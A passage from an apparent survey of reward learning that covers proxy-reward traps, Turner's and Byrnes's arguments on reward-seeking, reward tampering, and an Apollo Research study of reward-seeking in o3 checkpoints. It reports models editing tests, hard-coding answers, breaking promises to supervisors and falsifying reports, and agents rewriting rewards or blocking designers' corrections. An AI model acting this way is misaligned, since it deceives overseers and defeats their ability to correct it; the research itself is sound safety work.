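The proxy reward is correct except that it gives 1 instead of −1 in the instrumental state. Always moving earns 21 proxy points per round, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. The best policy for the proxy therefore stays there and gets a true average reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

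Any proxy reward above about 0.2 in the instrumental state has this effect. The result depends on how long the agent takes to return to the goal. With ε = 1/15, a value that Marklund and colleagues use in a diagram, a round takes only 17 steps. Always moving then earns 1.24 proxy points per step, and the same proxy does no harm.

The instrumental state has almost the same value as the goal, so mixing even a little value into the reward can trap the agent. A proxy that is 93% true reward and 7% V* gives the instrumental state a reward of about 0.37, which is enough to trap the agent when ε = 0.01. Marklund and colleagues prove that any nonzero share of value traps the agent if M is large enough and ε is small enough. If the proxy is V* itself, M only has to be slightly above 1.

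They identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable. The agent can't often visit states with high reward, and it can often visit states that have high value but a reward well below average. They haven't proved that these conditions are enough in general.

### Ladders, therapy and shutdown

The corridor has a similar structure. The robot can enter cell 5 only once, but it can return to cells 3 and 4 any number of times. When the reward for entering each cell is that cell's V*, the best policy is to move back and forth between cells 3 and 4, for a proxy return of about 95. That policy's true return is 0, less than the robot would get by going straight to the wrong exit.

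Marklund and colleagues take their main real example from the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting predicted reward without getting the key. In Private Eye, another agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues think this reward model may have rewarded almost catching the suspect, which is a different error.

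It is less clear why the reward model favoured the top of the ladder. In most of these experiments, a program compared the clips by their actual game score, and these reward models probably learned from such comparisons. Some versions also automatically ranked clips of an expert above clips of the agent's early play after it had learned to imitate the expert. This could have taught the reward model to reward everything the expert did on the way to the key. The case therefore shows what an agent does when a reward model rewards a means to a goal, but it isn't good evidence that people's foresight caused the error.

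Persistent exploitation of this kind occurred only when Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating the reward model and trained a new agent on it. When they kept collecting comparisons, the annotator could mark the useless behaviour as bad once it became common. Even then, the annotator's preference for clips that seemed to lead somewhere created "reward pits" in which the agent repeated fruitless behaviour.

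In one of two hypothetical cases that Marklund and colleagues also describe, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, first for a minute and then for longer. If the AI's reward model learned from the choices of professional therapists, it may reward each short success. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI could collect more reward by never moving on to longer periods.

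In the other case, people want an AI system to shut down, and the reward model gives some reward for each step towards shutdown. The system could then keep taking such steps without ever shutting down. The usual argument is that an agent would avoid shutdown because staying on helps it achieve almost any other goal, but here the agent would stay on because it gets rewards for preparing to shut down.

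### Why one mistake is mild and the other severe

Like any shaped reward, an advantage includes a penalty for leaving a good state, so an agent can't gain reward by going in circles. A value has no such penalty, so an agent trained with a value as its reward may gain by returning to good states repeatedly.

In the three-state example, staying in the instrumental state has an advantage of about −1.19 per step, which is the reward of −1 minus the average of 0.19 that the agent forgoes. An agent trained on exact advantages would leave at once, while one trained on V* gets 18.6 for every step it stays.

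Comparisons of two steps from the same state can't show whether people are judging by value or by advantage. Advantage subtracts the value of the starting state, but that value is the same for both steps, so it cancels. If the learned function may depend only on the state, as in Marklund and colleagues' proof, it will equal V plus a constant even when people judge by regret, because a function of the state alone can't represent an advantage.

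A function of both state and action can represent an advantage, but whether the program learns one depends on how people judge. People who judge by regret prefer going right from cell 2 to going left from cell 4, and from this the program can infer that cell 4 was a better place to start. People who judge by reward plus final value are indifferent between the two moves, and from enough comparisons like this the program learns Q* instead, up to a constant. Using Q* as the reward for each move in the corridor is no better than using V*, because shuttling between cells 3 and 4 forever would return about 85, while walking to the exit would return only 24.3.

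Knox and colleagues' result therefore shows that mistaking advantage for reward does little harm only when people subtract the value of the starting position and the program learns the advantage accurately. Even a mostly accurate estimate can contain an error that makes the total learned reward around a loop positive, which can lead the agent to keep repeating that loop.

### Learning the reward and the value separately

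A program can also assume that people judge by reward plus final value, learn r and V as separate functions, and train the agent only on r. Marklund and Van Roy worked out when each assumption leads to a reward function that ranks behaviour as people would. The table's results apply when there is unlimited data of a suitable kind and, in the middle row, when the program also knows the true dynamics.

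| People judge by | Program assumes reward collected | Program assumes regret | Program assumes reward plus final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward collected | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| Reward plus final value | No | No | Yes |

The third assumption works in the first row because the program can learn V = 0. The middle row depends on people's beliefs because an advantage combines what people want with how they think the world works. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach a treasure at the right edge of a grid and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right. They will prefer clips in which the robot moves left. A program that learns from their regret and knows the true dynamics will infer that they want the robot to push against the left wall.

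Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people with this disagreement on a 5 × 5 grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but only one believed it could pass through walls. Although the two made different choices, the program recovered the same reward function from each. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both segments ended in the same state, because the value of that state then cancels out.

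Potential shaping of r, with a matching change to V, shifts a segment's score by an amount that depends only on the segment's starting state. If both segments in every comparison start in the same state, their scores shift by the same amount, so no number of comparisons can reveal the change. This is usually the case for language models, because people compare responses to the same prompt. We therefore can't tell from their choices alone how much of a response's score is for what it gives the user now and how much is for what the people comparing expect to follow.

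## Whether a trained agent pursues its reward

Suppose training has produced a corridor robot that goes right from every cell. The reward of 10 for entering cell 5 explains how the robot came to go right, but doesn't show that the robot is trying to get the 10. It may be trying to reach cell 5, or it may only have a habit of going right. The claim that a policy aims at reward goes beyond its training history, because it describes how the policy will choose in situations that its training never included.

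Someone could test whether the robot aims at reward by changing the corridor after training. Suppose they disconnect the sensor in cell 5, so that entering the cell gives no reward, and put a button in cell 1 that sends the robot a reward of 10. A robot that knows about both changes and aims at reward will go left, while one that wants to be in cell 5, or only has a habit of going right, will go right.

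In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner proposed a test for whether an agent is a reward optimiser. An agent qualifies if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. The test depends only on the agent's choices, so an agent can be a reward optimiser without containing any explicit representation of reward. Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not, in general, produce reward optimisers.

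### Turner's argument

Turner describes reward as something that strengthens whatever computations led to it, based on what reward does inside the learning algorithm. In a policy-gradient update, the return only sets how much more or less probable each action becomes. The network does not need to receive the return as an input, and nobody has to compute it after training.

Turner's next premise is that when a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens the computations its network was running at the time, which were about rubbish, bins and arm movements. It could strengthen thoughts about reward only if the robot already had such thoughts and they helped it choose the action. He compares this to eating pizza with friends. The pleasure strengthens the tendency to walk to the pizza shop and take a bite, but it makes a person seek pleasure for its own sake only if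 they were already eating for that reason.

Later, the robot may become capable enough to understand that a button controls its reward, but Turner argues that by then it has other aims. If it wants rubbish to end up in bins, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and that less rubbish would then reach the bins. This gives it a reason to leave the button alone, and an agent with almost any other aim would have a similar reason.

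Turner also answers two arguments for the opposite view. One appeals to convergence theorems, which guarantee that algorithms such as Q-learning find the best policy for the reward function, even if that policy is to press the reward button. But the guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. A real robot that did so would soon destroy itself, and an agent can avoid trying some actions at all, as a person can choose never to try cocaine.

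The other argument is that training selects the policies that collect the most reward, so it must select for wanting reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced animals that want food and sex.

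Turner concludes from this that trained agents will not primarily value their reward signal, and that a reward function is better understood as a training schedule than as a utility function. The experiments of Singh and colleagues fit the second conclusion well, since their best reward functions penalised thirst even though thirst did not reduce fitness. But a reward function can serve as both a training schedule and a utility function, as it does when a designer gives it to a planner.

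The reply about selection is sound because one pattern of behaviour fits many goals, which is also why inverse reinforcement learning is ambiguous. But if training can't distinguish wanting reward from wanting the task done, it favours neither. Turner's argument therefore depends on the claim that agents acquire other aims before they have any concept of reward.

### Planners and policies that learn

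Turner limited his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, so it does not cover agents that plan. A program that runs value iteration on the corridor maximises its given reward function by construction. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several responses and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest, so each use is a search for a high score. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would take control of its reward, but he doubts that real training produces anything like it.

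Restricting the argument to model-free methods protects it less than it seems to, because these methods can produce a policy that itself learns or plans. The writer Gwern Branwen illustrates this with a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a high reward. A simple network without memory learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it even if someone swaps the levers after training. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, can adapt if it receives its past rewards as input and is trained with the same algorithm on levers that are swapped from time to time. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches, even though its weights are frozen.

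A calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and there is a 99% chance that left is still the good one. The odds that the levers have swapped are then 1 to 99, and each failure on the left multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After three failures in a row the odds are 64 to 99, so left is still the better choice. After a fourth they are 256 to 99, and right becomes the better choice. A network that approximates this calculation earns more reward, so an algorithm with no model of the levers can train a network to model them.

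Model-free training can also produce planning. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) studied recurrent agents trained without a model in ForageWorld, a simulated world where agents search for food. It reports that the agents developed a memory for food patches and implicitly planned their future moves.

Gwern's example shows that "the agents this algorithm trains don't seek reward" doesn't follow from "this algorithm doesn't seek reward". It doesn't show that the recurrent network would pass Turner's test, since the network's task is only to pull the lever that gives reward. The network also receives its past rewards as input, which language models in training usually don't. But a language model can form beliefs about what its grader will check, and those beliefs can guide its behaviour much as observed rewards guide the recurrent network.

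### Byrnes on plans and the value function

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like the human brain, argues that reward influences behaviour through the learned value function. A foresighted agent carries out a plan if its value function rates the plan highly. The reward function is used only afterwards, when the reward the agent receives corrects the value function through temporal-difference learning. Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug. The reward function would score the drug very highly, but the person's value function rates becoming an addict as bad, so they never take the drug and the correction never happens.

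The corridor example shows both parts of this claim. Suppose someone raises the reward for entering cell 1 from 1 to 50. In cell 2, the robot's learned Q-values are still 1 for going left and 8.1 for going right, so it goes right. If it goes left by accident, Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5 raises the estimate for going left to 25.5, and the robot will go left from then on. The person who avoids the drug can foresee such a change and guard against it, but the robot can't.

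Byrnes's view answers part of de Font-Reaulx's objection to nativism, the theory that human reward consists of innate signals. People can refuse to press a button that triggers those signals directly, even if the signals trained them, because their value function, not the signals, judges the idea of pressing it.

It also leaves more room for reward-seeking than Turner's argument does. If an agent has a concept of its own reward, that concept predicts reward at least as well as its concepts of pizza or tidy rooms do, so learning can attach value to it too. How much value depends on what else the agent has learned to care about, and when it learned to.

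### Reward tampering

An agent tampers with its reward if it changes how the reward is computed or what information the computation uses. In 2019 Tom Everitt and colleagues compared planning agents that treat this possibility differently. One kind predicts the reward signals it will receive and chooses the plan with the highest total. Another predicts events in the world and judges them by its current reward function, even if it expects that function to change.

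Suppose the corridor robot can spend its first step rewriting its reward program so that every later step gives a reward of 100. An agent that chooses actions by predicting its future reward signals will do this and then shuttle back and forth forever, for a return of 0.9 × 100/(1 − 0.9) = 900. An agent that evaluates the same plan with its current reward function gives the shuttling a score of 0, so it goes to cell 5 instead, for a return of 8.1.

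Planning by the current function has a drawback if the designers want to correct a mistake. Suppose they are about to swap the rewards of the two exits, and the robot can prevent this by spending one step disconnecting the update. If it foresees that the update would send it left, it expects a score of only 1 by its current function. Disconnecting the update and then going right scores 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, so the robot resists the correction. Everitt and colleagues also describe a version that plans as if its later choices would still serve the current function whatever happens to the reward program. This version expects to gain nothing from tampering or from resisting correction.

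| What the agent maximises | Rewrites its reward program? | Blocks the designers' change? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward signals | Yes (900 against 8.1) | No (7.29 against 10) |
| Current reward function, foreseeing changes in its own behaviour | No (0 against 8.1) | Yes (7.29 against 1) |
| Current reward function, ignoring such changes | No (7.29 against 8.1) | No (7.29 against 8.1) |

An agent that keeps its current reward function can still tamper with the function's inputs. If the function reads a camera image, a picture of cell 5 held in front of the camera earns the same reward as cell 5 itself. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, and one of their remedies is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what it observes.

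In these designs, somebody has decided what the planner maximises, but nobody makes that decision for a trained network. A comment on *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay about how reward-seeking emerges, distinguishes whether such a network plans ahead from whether it treats the grading process as something it can change. An AI rewarded according to a user's heart rate, sleep and step count might seize the computer that calculates the reward, or it might force the user to exercise. It could plan either carefully, but only seizing the computer involves treating the grading process as part of the environment. A policy without foresight could also arrive at either behaviour by trial and error.

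### Turner's reply about reward hacking

Language models often cheat on coding tasks, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Many readers took this "reward hacking" as evidence against Turner. He later replied that the term covers two phenomena. Reward optimisation means increasing the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. Specification gaming means finding an unintended solution that earns a high reward. Hard-coding answers is specification gaming, which Turner's argument did not rule out.

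Evidence of deliberate tampering was indeed scarce in the experiment he cites. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious cheating, then gave it the chance to edit its own reward function. The model did so in far less than 1% of trials.

Turner adds that a model's written reasoning can't show conclusively what motivates it. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, imitating texts about AI, seeking reward as a means to another goal, or seeking reward for its own sake.

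But Turner withdrew one of his original arguments. A language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it can already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning then strengthens. This undermines the claim about order that much of the 2022 argument depended on. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He would consider himself wrong if a model trained this way chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations and also tried to influence the reward signal.

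### Goal misgeneralisation

In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles competently, so it had kept its skills but was using them for something other than getting the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compare it to a program for diagnosing pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

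The CoinRun result supports Turner's point that training that selects for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. The reward function was correct throughout training, but the agent learned to move to the right.

A designer can discourage this mistake by moving the coin during training, so that running right no longer earns the reward every time. Højmark and colleagues point out that the same remedy may not work against an agent that seeks reward. As long as such an agent correctly works out what the grader rewards, it will get the coin wherever the designer puts it, and no training environment will penalise its motive.

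### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore tested models by changing their beliefs. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model, such as a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor.

The researchers fine-tuned models on invented articles, memos and style guides that described the grader's preferences as fact. The documents never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models couldn't simply copy the behaviour. Stating the preferences in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model chose what users wanted, reasoning that graders would reward this.

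A single belief is still ambiguous. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and begins to write them. It may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs:

- In copy 1, the grader wants comprehensions and users want ordinary loops.
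- In copy 2, the grader wants ordinary loops and users want comprehensions.

The difference between the copies' rates of writing comprehensions is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows users. The researchers usually report it in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a percentage that starts near 0 or 100 can't move much closer to that limit.

The researchers first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible, but a general tilt towards the grader in the documents could produce the same result. Comparisons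 between stages of one model's training are more reliable, since the same tilt would affect every stage.

The main experiment made such a comparison using four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies, covering three aspects of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over each of the others grew during the run, while preferences between the other three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

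Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In this task, the model has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but then needs the tool to finish the work. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise and gives the difference in log-odds.

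| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before any of this fine-tuning, so the documents did not introduce the dishonesty. The model largely stopped breaking its promise when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though it also believed that its developers wanted the task finished. In a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report, the late checkpoint's behaviour again depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early checkpoint's did.

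In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the late checkpoint's reasoning includes a reminder that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It also includes the claim that the checkpoint's responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, a plan to use the tool anyway, and the sentence "This is explicit deception".

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than that particular way of cheating.

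How far this generalises is unclear. The increase during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), one person's course project, reports a failed attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Højmark and colleagues say that they had to revise their documents and training extensively before the method worked, and that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the method needs adjusting. The failure is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect, but it is weak evidence against the effect in o3.

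### What the o3 results mean for the earlier arguments

The late checkpoint doesn't meet Turner's standard for a reward optimiser. It still completes the task when it breaks its promise, so it never has to choose between the task and the reward, and it doesn't try to alter the reward signal. It also doesn't give anything up by choosing single quotation marks over double ones. The results are therefore consistent with his prediction, but they count against a broader reading of his argument, in which thoughts about reward play only a minor part in what trained agents do. In the promise task, whether the model was usually honest or usually dishonest depended on a belief about the grader.

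This result strengthens Gwern's objection. The copies changed their behaviour to suit the grader's tastes after receiving documents about them, even though they got no rewards for doing so. A policy consisting only of habits strengthened by past reward should have stayed the same, just as the simple network kept pulling the left lever.

The results don't show whether Byrnes is right, because the experiment didn't test how the model evaluates its plans. They fit his account if training has attached value to pleasing the grader. Everitt and colleagues distinguish an agent that predicts reward signals from one that holds on to its present reward function. A model that follows whatever it believes the grader currently rewards is more like the first. That kind of agent would also tamper with its reward if it could, but the model had no opportunity to do so in these tasks.

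The experiment also doesn't show why the model wants to please its grader. Approval might be a terminal goal, valued for itself, or an instrumental one, for example a way to avoid retraining so that the model can pursue something else later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests a reason to expect a terminal goal. A model that pleases its grader only for the sake of a hidden goal needs extra reasoning to check whether doing so still serves that goal. If this reasoning is never needed during training, it may disappear, leaving a model that simply seeks whatever training selects for. This argument is speculative, and it is weak if the extra reasoning is so brief that it takes almost no computation.

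### When training favours reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* offers a mathematical toy model of how such a motive could spread. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about the grader and those where it relies on skills specific to the task. Let p be the probability that it reasons about the grader, s_R its chance of success when it does, and s_L its chance when it doesn't. In a single environment, the expected reward is

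J = p × s_R + (1 − p) × s_L

If everything is equally easy to learn, gradient ascent on J changes the log-odds of p at the rate p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L) and the log-odds of s_L at the rate (1 − p)s_L(1 − s_L). Reasoning about the grader becomes more common as long as it works better than the alternative, but the alternative improves with practice and gets most of the practice while p is small.

Suppose the model reasons about its grader 1% of the time, with a 60% chance of success, and otherwise succeeds 20% of the time. The two rates are then about 0.004 and 0.158, so the task-specific skill improves 40 times as fast and may close the gap in success rates before reasoning about the grader becomes common. Reward-seeking can still come to dominate if its initial advantage is large enough or if it improves much faster with practice.

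Training in more environments can favor reward-seeking. Suppose a habit of thinking about the grader carries over completely from one environment to another, while skills such as solving mazes and writing sonnets don't carry over at all. Forty environments like this one then raise the log-odds of p as fast as those of each separate skill. In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking could win from a lower starting probability if there were enough different environments. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplied the number of environments needed by about the same factor.

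This bears on Turner's reply about selection. In one environment, reward may always coincide with reaching a red object. Across hundreds of unrelated tasks, few things always coincide with reward, apart from reward itself and the grader's approval. An agent can still earn full reward by learning separate skills for each task, so varied training doesn't have to produce a reward-seeker. But a single habit that helps on every task has an advantage.

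The conclusion depends on assumptions that nobody has yet measured in a large training run. Reward-seeking must give better results on average at the start, and it must carry over between environments at least as well as the other skills. The essay's model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help an agent that reasons about the grader, which the essay calls unrealistic. The model leaves out the computation this reasoning takes. As one commenter points out, an agent that has to solve the task anyway may gain little by also thinking about its grader, but one general strategy could take less computation than hundreds of separate ones. The essay proposes testing its model on language models whose starting habits and skills researchers have set deliberately.

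Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, replaces the toy model with a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, so researchers can measure them instead of arguing about which motives training ought to favour. Apollo Research has tested it on several training pipelines and models. If developers can identify the pressure behind an unwanted trait, they can change the training that causes it, which may work better than penalising a reward-seeker that has learned to satisfy its grader.

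## Which function should carry human goals: design choices compared

When training an agent, designers can turn a person's judgement into a reward function, treat it as evidence about a reward the agent doesn't know, use it to rate actions by their long-run effects, or build it into the objective. These designs differ in how much damage a mistaken judgement does and how long a correct one stays useful.

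### A fixed reward function with errors

In the most common design, developers write or learn a reward function, and a program then maximises it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent always optimises an approximation. Even an approximation with a tiny average error can lead to a very bad policy.

Suppose a program learns the corridor's rewards from 1,000 recorded moves and gets 999 of them right. Its one error is to learn a reward of 5 instead of 0 for stepping left from cell 4. The mean squared error is only 25/1,000 = 0.025. But the best policy for the learned rewards moves the robot back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever, because this has a learned return of 21.3, compared with 8.1 for the direct route. The policy's true return is 0, so the regret is 8.1, the entire return of the direct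 route.

The learned reward's average error was small because the robot in the original data hardly ever made that move, but the new policy makes it about every second step. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore argues that a learned reward should be judged by the true value of the policy it produces, not by its accuracy on the original data.

The same shift happens when developers train a language model on a reward model's scores. The reward model learned from an earlier version's responses, and the policy's responses become less like these as training continues. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model every few updates on the old comparisons, giving more weight to responses that have become more probable. In the corridor, the step left from cell 4 would count about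 500 times as much as before. The method improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but it can't help with responses missing from the old data.

Some errors are harmless, and a few help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses how policy-gradient training moves probability between responses. In the simplest version of its model, the logit of a response rises at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. Suppose a language model can give a best response with a true reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, and various bad ones with −1. The starting probabilities are 0.01 for the best response, 0.2 for the mediocre one and 0.79 for the bad ones combined, so the average reward is −0.62.

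| | Rate for the best response | Rate for the mediocre response |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 | 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 |
| Mediocre response wrongly scored −1 | 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020 | 0.2 × (−0.02) = −0.004 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre response gains probability about 17 times as fast as the best one, and training can get stuck on it. Scoring the mediocre response below its true reward prevents this. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out improbable enough. By the same reasoning, giving a bad but common response a middling score can slow training, even if the best response still scores higher.

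They also classify an error as benign if the wrongly scored response is very improbable at the start. Their guarantee covers only a limited amount of training, and the maximum starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. It therefore doesn't apply to the corridor example, where the robot optimised its learned rewards completely and an error on a rare move was disastrous.

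These results make it hard to certify a reward function without knowing which model it will train. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. Using another reward model as a proxy for the ground truth, they checked whether a reward model's accuracy at ranking responses predicted how much the language model improved. They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores a ranking error if the worse response scores below the language model's current average. This version usually predicted improvement better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

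In another experiment, a model had to satisfy two constraints at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, the model could learn only the easier one if each earned half the reward, but it could learn both if only responses that satisfied both were rewarded. When the two were about equally easy at the start, either method tended to work.

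### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward function with particular situations in mind. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, introduced, the robot takes the written function as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that the designer chose a function that produces good behaviour in the environment where they tested it. The probability of an intended reward function r, given the written one, is then proportional to

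P(r) × exp(β × J_r(π̃)) / Z(r)

Here P(r) is the prior, and π̃ is the policy that the written rewards produce in the test environment. J_r(π̃) is that policy's return under r, and β measures how reliably the designer chooses well. Z(r) sums the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written.

Suppose the designer writes the usual corridor rewards, with 0 for everything except the exits. The robot then has to work in a corridor with lava in cell 4. It considers two hypotheses, that lava is harmless or that entering it should give a reward of −20. The designer could have written either 0 or −20 as the reward for lava.

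If the test corridor had no lava, both versions would have sent the robot right, for a return of 8.1. Whatever the designer wanted, they would have been equally likely to write either one, so the written 0 gives no information about their goals. If the test corridor had lava in cell 4, writing 0 would have sent the robot through it and writing −20 would have sent it left. With β = 1, a designer who thinks lava is harmful would write 0 only about once in 54,000 times.

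| | Lava is harmless | Lava costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 90% | 10% |
| Probability after a test without lava | 90% | 10% |
| Probability after a test with lava | 99.9998% | 0.0002% |
| Return for going right through lava | 8.1 | −9.9 |
| Return for going left | 1 | 1 |

Uncertainty doesn't by itself make the robot careful. After the test without lava, going right has an expected return of 0.9 × 8.1 + 0.1 × (−9.9) = 6.3, so a robot that maximises expected return walks through the lava. It would do the same if it were certain that lava costs 2, the average over the two hypotheses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst hypothesis, under which going right returns −9.9, so it goes left.

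"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a grid with dirt, grass and a target. The designer's test map had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the maps where the robot later worked. A robot that took the written rewards literally often drove into the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. The method also worked when the robot saw only 50 raw sensor readings per cell and wasn't told that lava was a separate category. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

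The main objection to worst-case planning is that it makes a robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. It also needs a common reference point, because adding a constant to the rewards under one hypothesis can change which hypothesis looks worst. The method is also limited to the reward functions in its prior. Their version used rewards that were linear in known features, while *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of true rewards for which a program can approximate the posterior.

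### Assistance games

A robot that can ask the designer has less need to assume the worst. Suppose asking about the lava takes one step. The robot then goes right if lava is harmless and left if it isn't, for an expected return of 0.9 × (0.9 × 8.1 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 6.65, compared with 6.3 for going right without asking. Even a robot that simply maximises expected return will therefore ask. It stops asking if it puts the chance that lava is harmful below about 7%, so it still needs a roughly accurate estimate of that chance.

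An assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, extends this idea to a whole task. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state and on both their actions. Only the person knows θ, which describes the goal, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. The assistant gains nothing by misleading the person, because its return depends on the true goal and not on the person's opinion of its work.

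Researchers had solved assistance games with only about ten possible goals or fewer before Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with about 10⁴⁰⁰ in *AssistanceZero*. In their game, a version of Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The reward is +1 for each correct block placement or removal and −1 for each incorrect one.

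The assistant trained with PPO learned to do almost nothing, because an assistant that doesn't know the goal places most blocks wrongly early in training. Even with extra training aids, it built only 7% of the house. One aid rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the person from building.

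The AssistanceZero algorithm separates working out the goal from acting on it. One neural network predicts the blueprint, the person's next action and the future reward, and also suggests actions. A tree search then uses these predictions to plan. The table shows how the assistants performed with a simulated person over 1,000 houses. The imitation assistant learned to copy an expert human helper.

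| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections, such as by removing the remaining wrong blocks of the same kind after someone removed one or two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the imitation assistant, which was trained on only about nine recorded sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply to single moves in this game.

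An assistance game needs an accurate model of how people act on their goals, so it shares the main problem of inverse reinforcement learning. Models of people that simply maximised reward predicted real builders' actions badly. The best model combined planning with imitation of five real people. The experiment also made the rest of the problem easy, because a program computed the true reward from the blueprint during training, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. The experiment shows that an assistant can handle a huge number of possible goals, but not what happens if the person wants something the designers left out.

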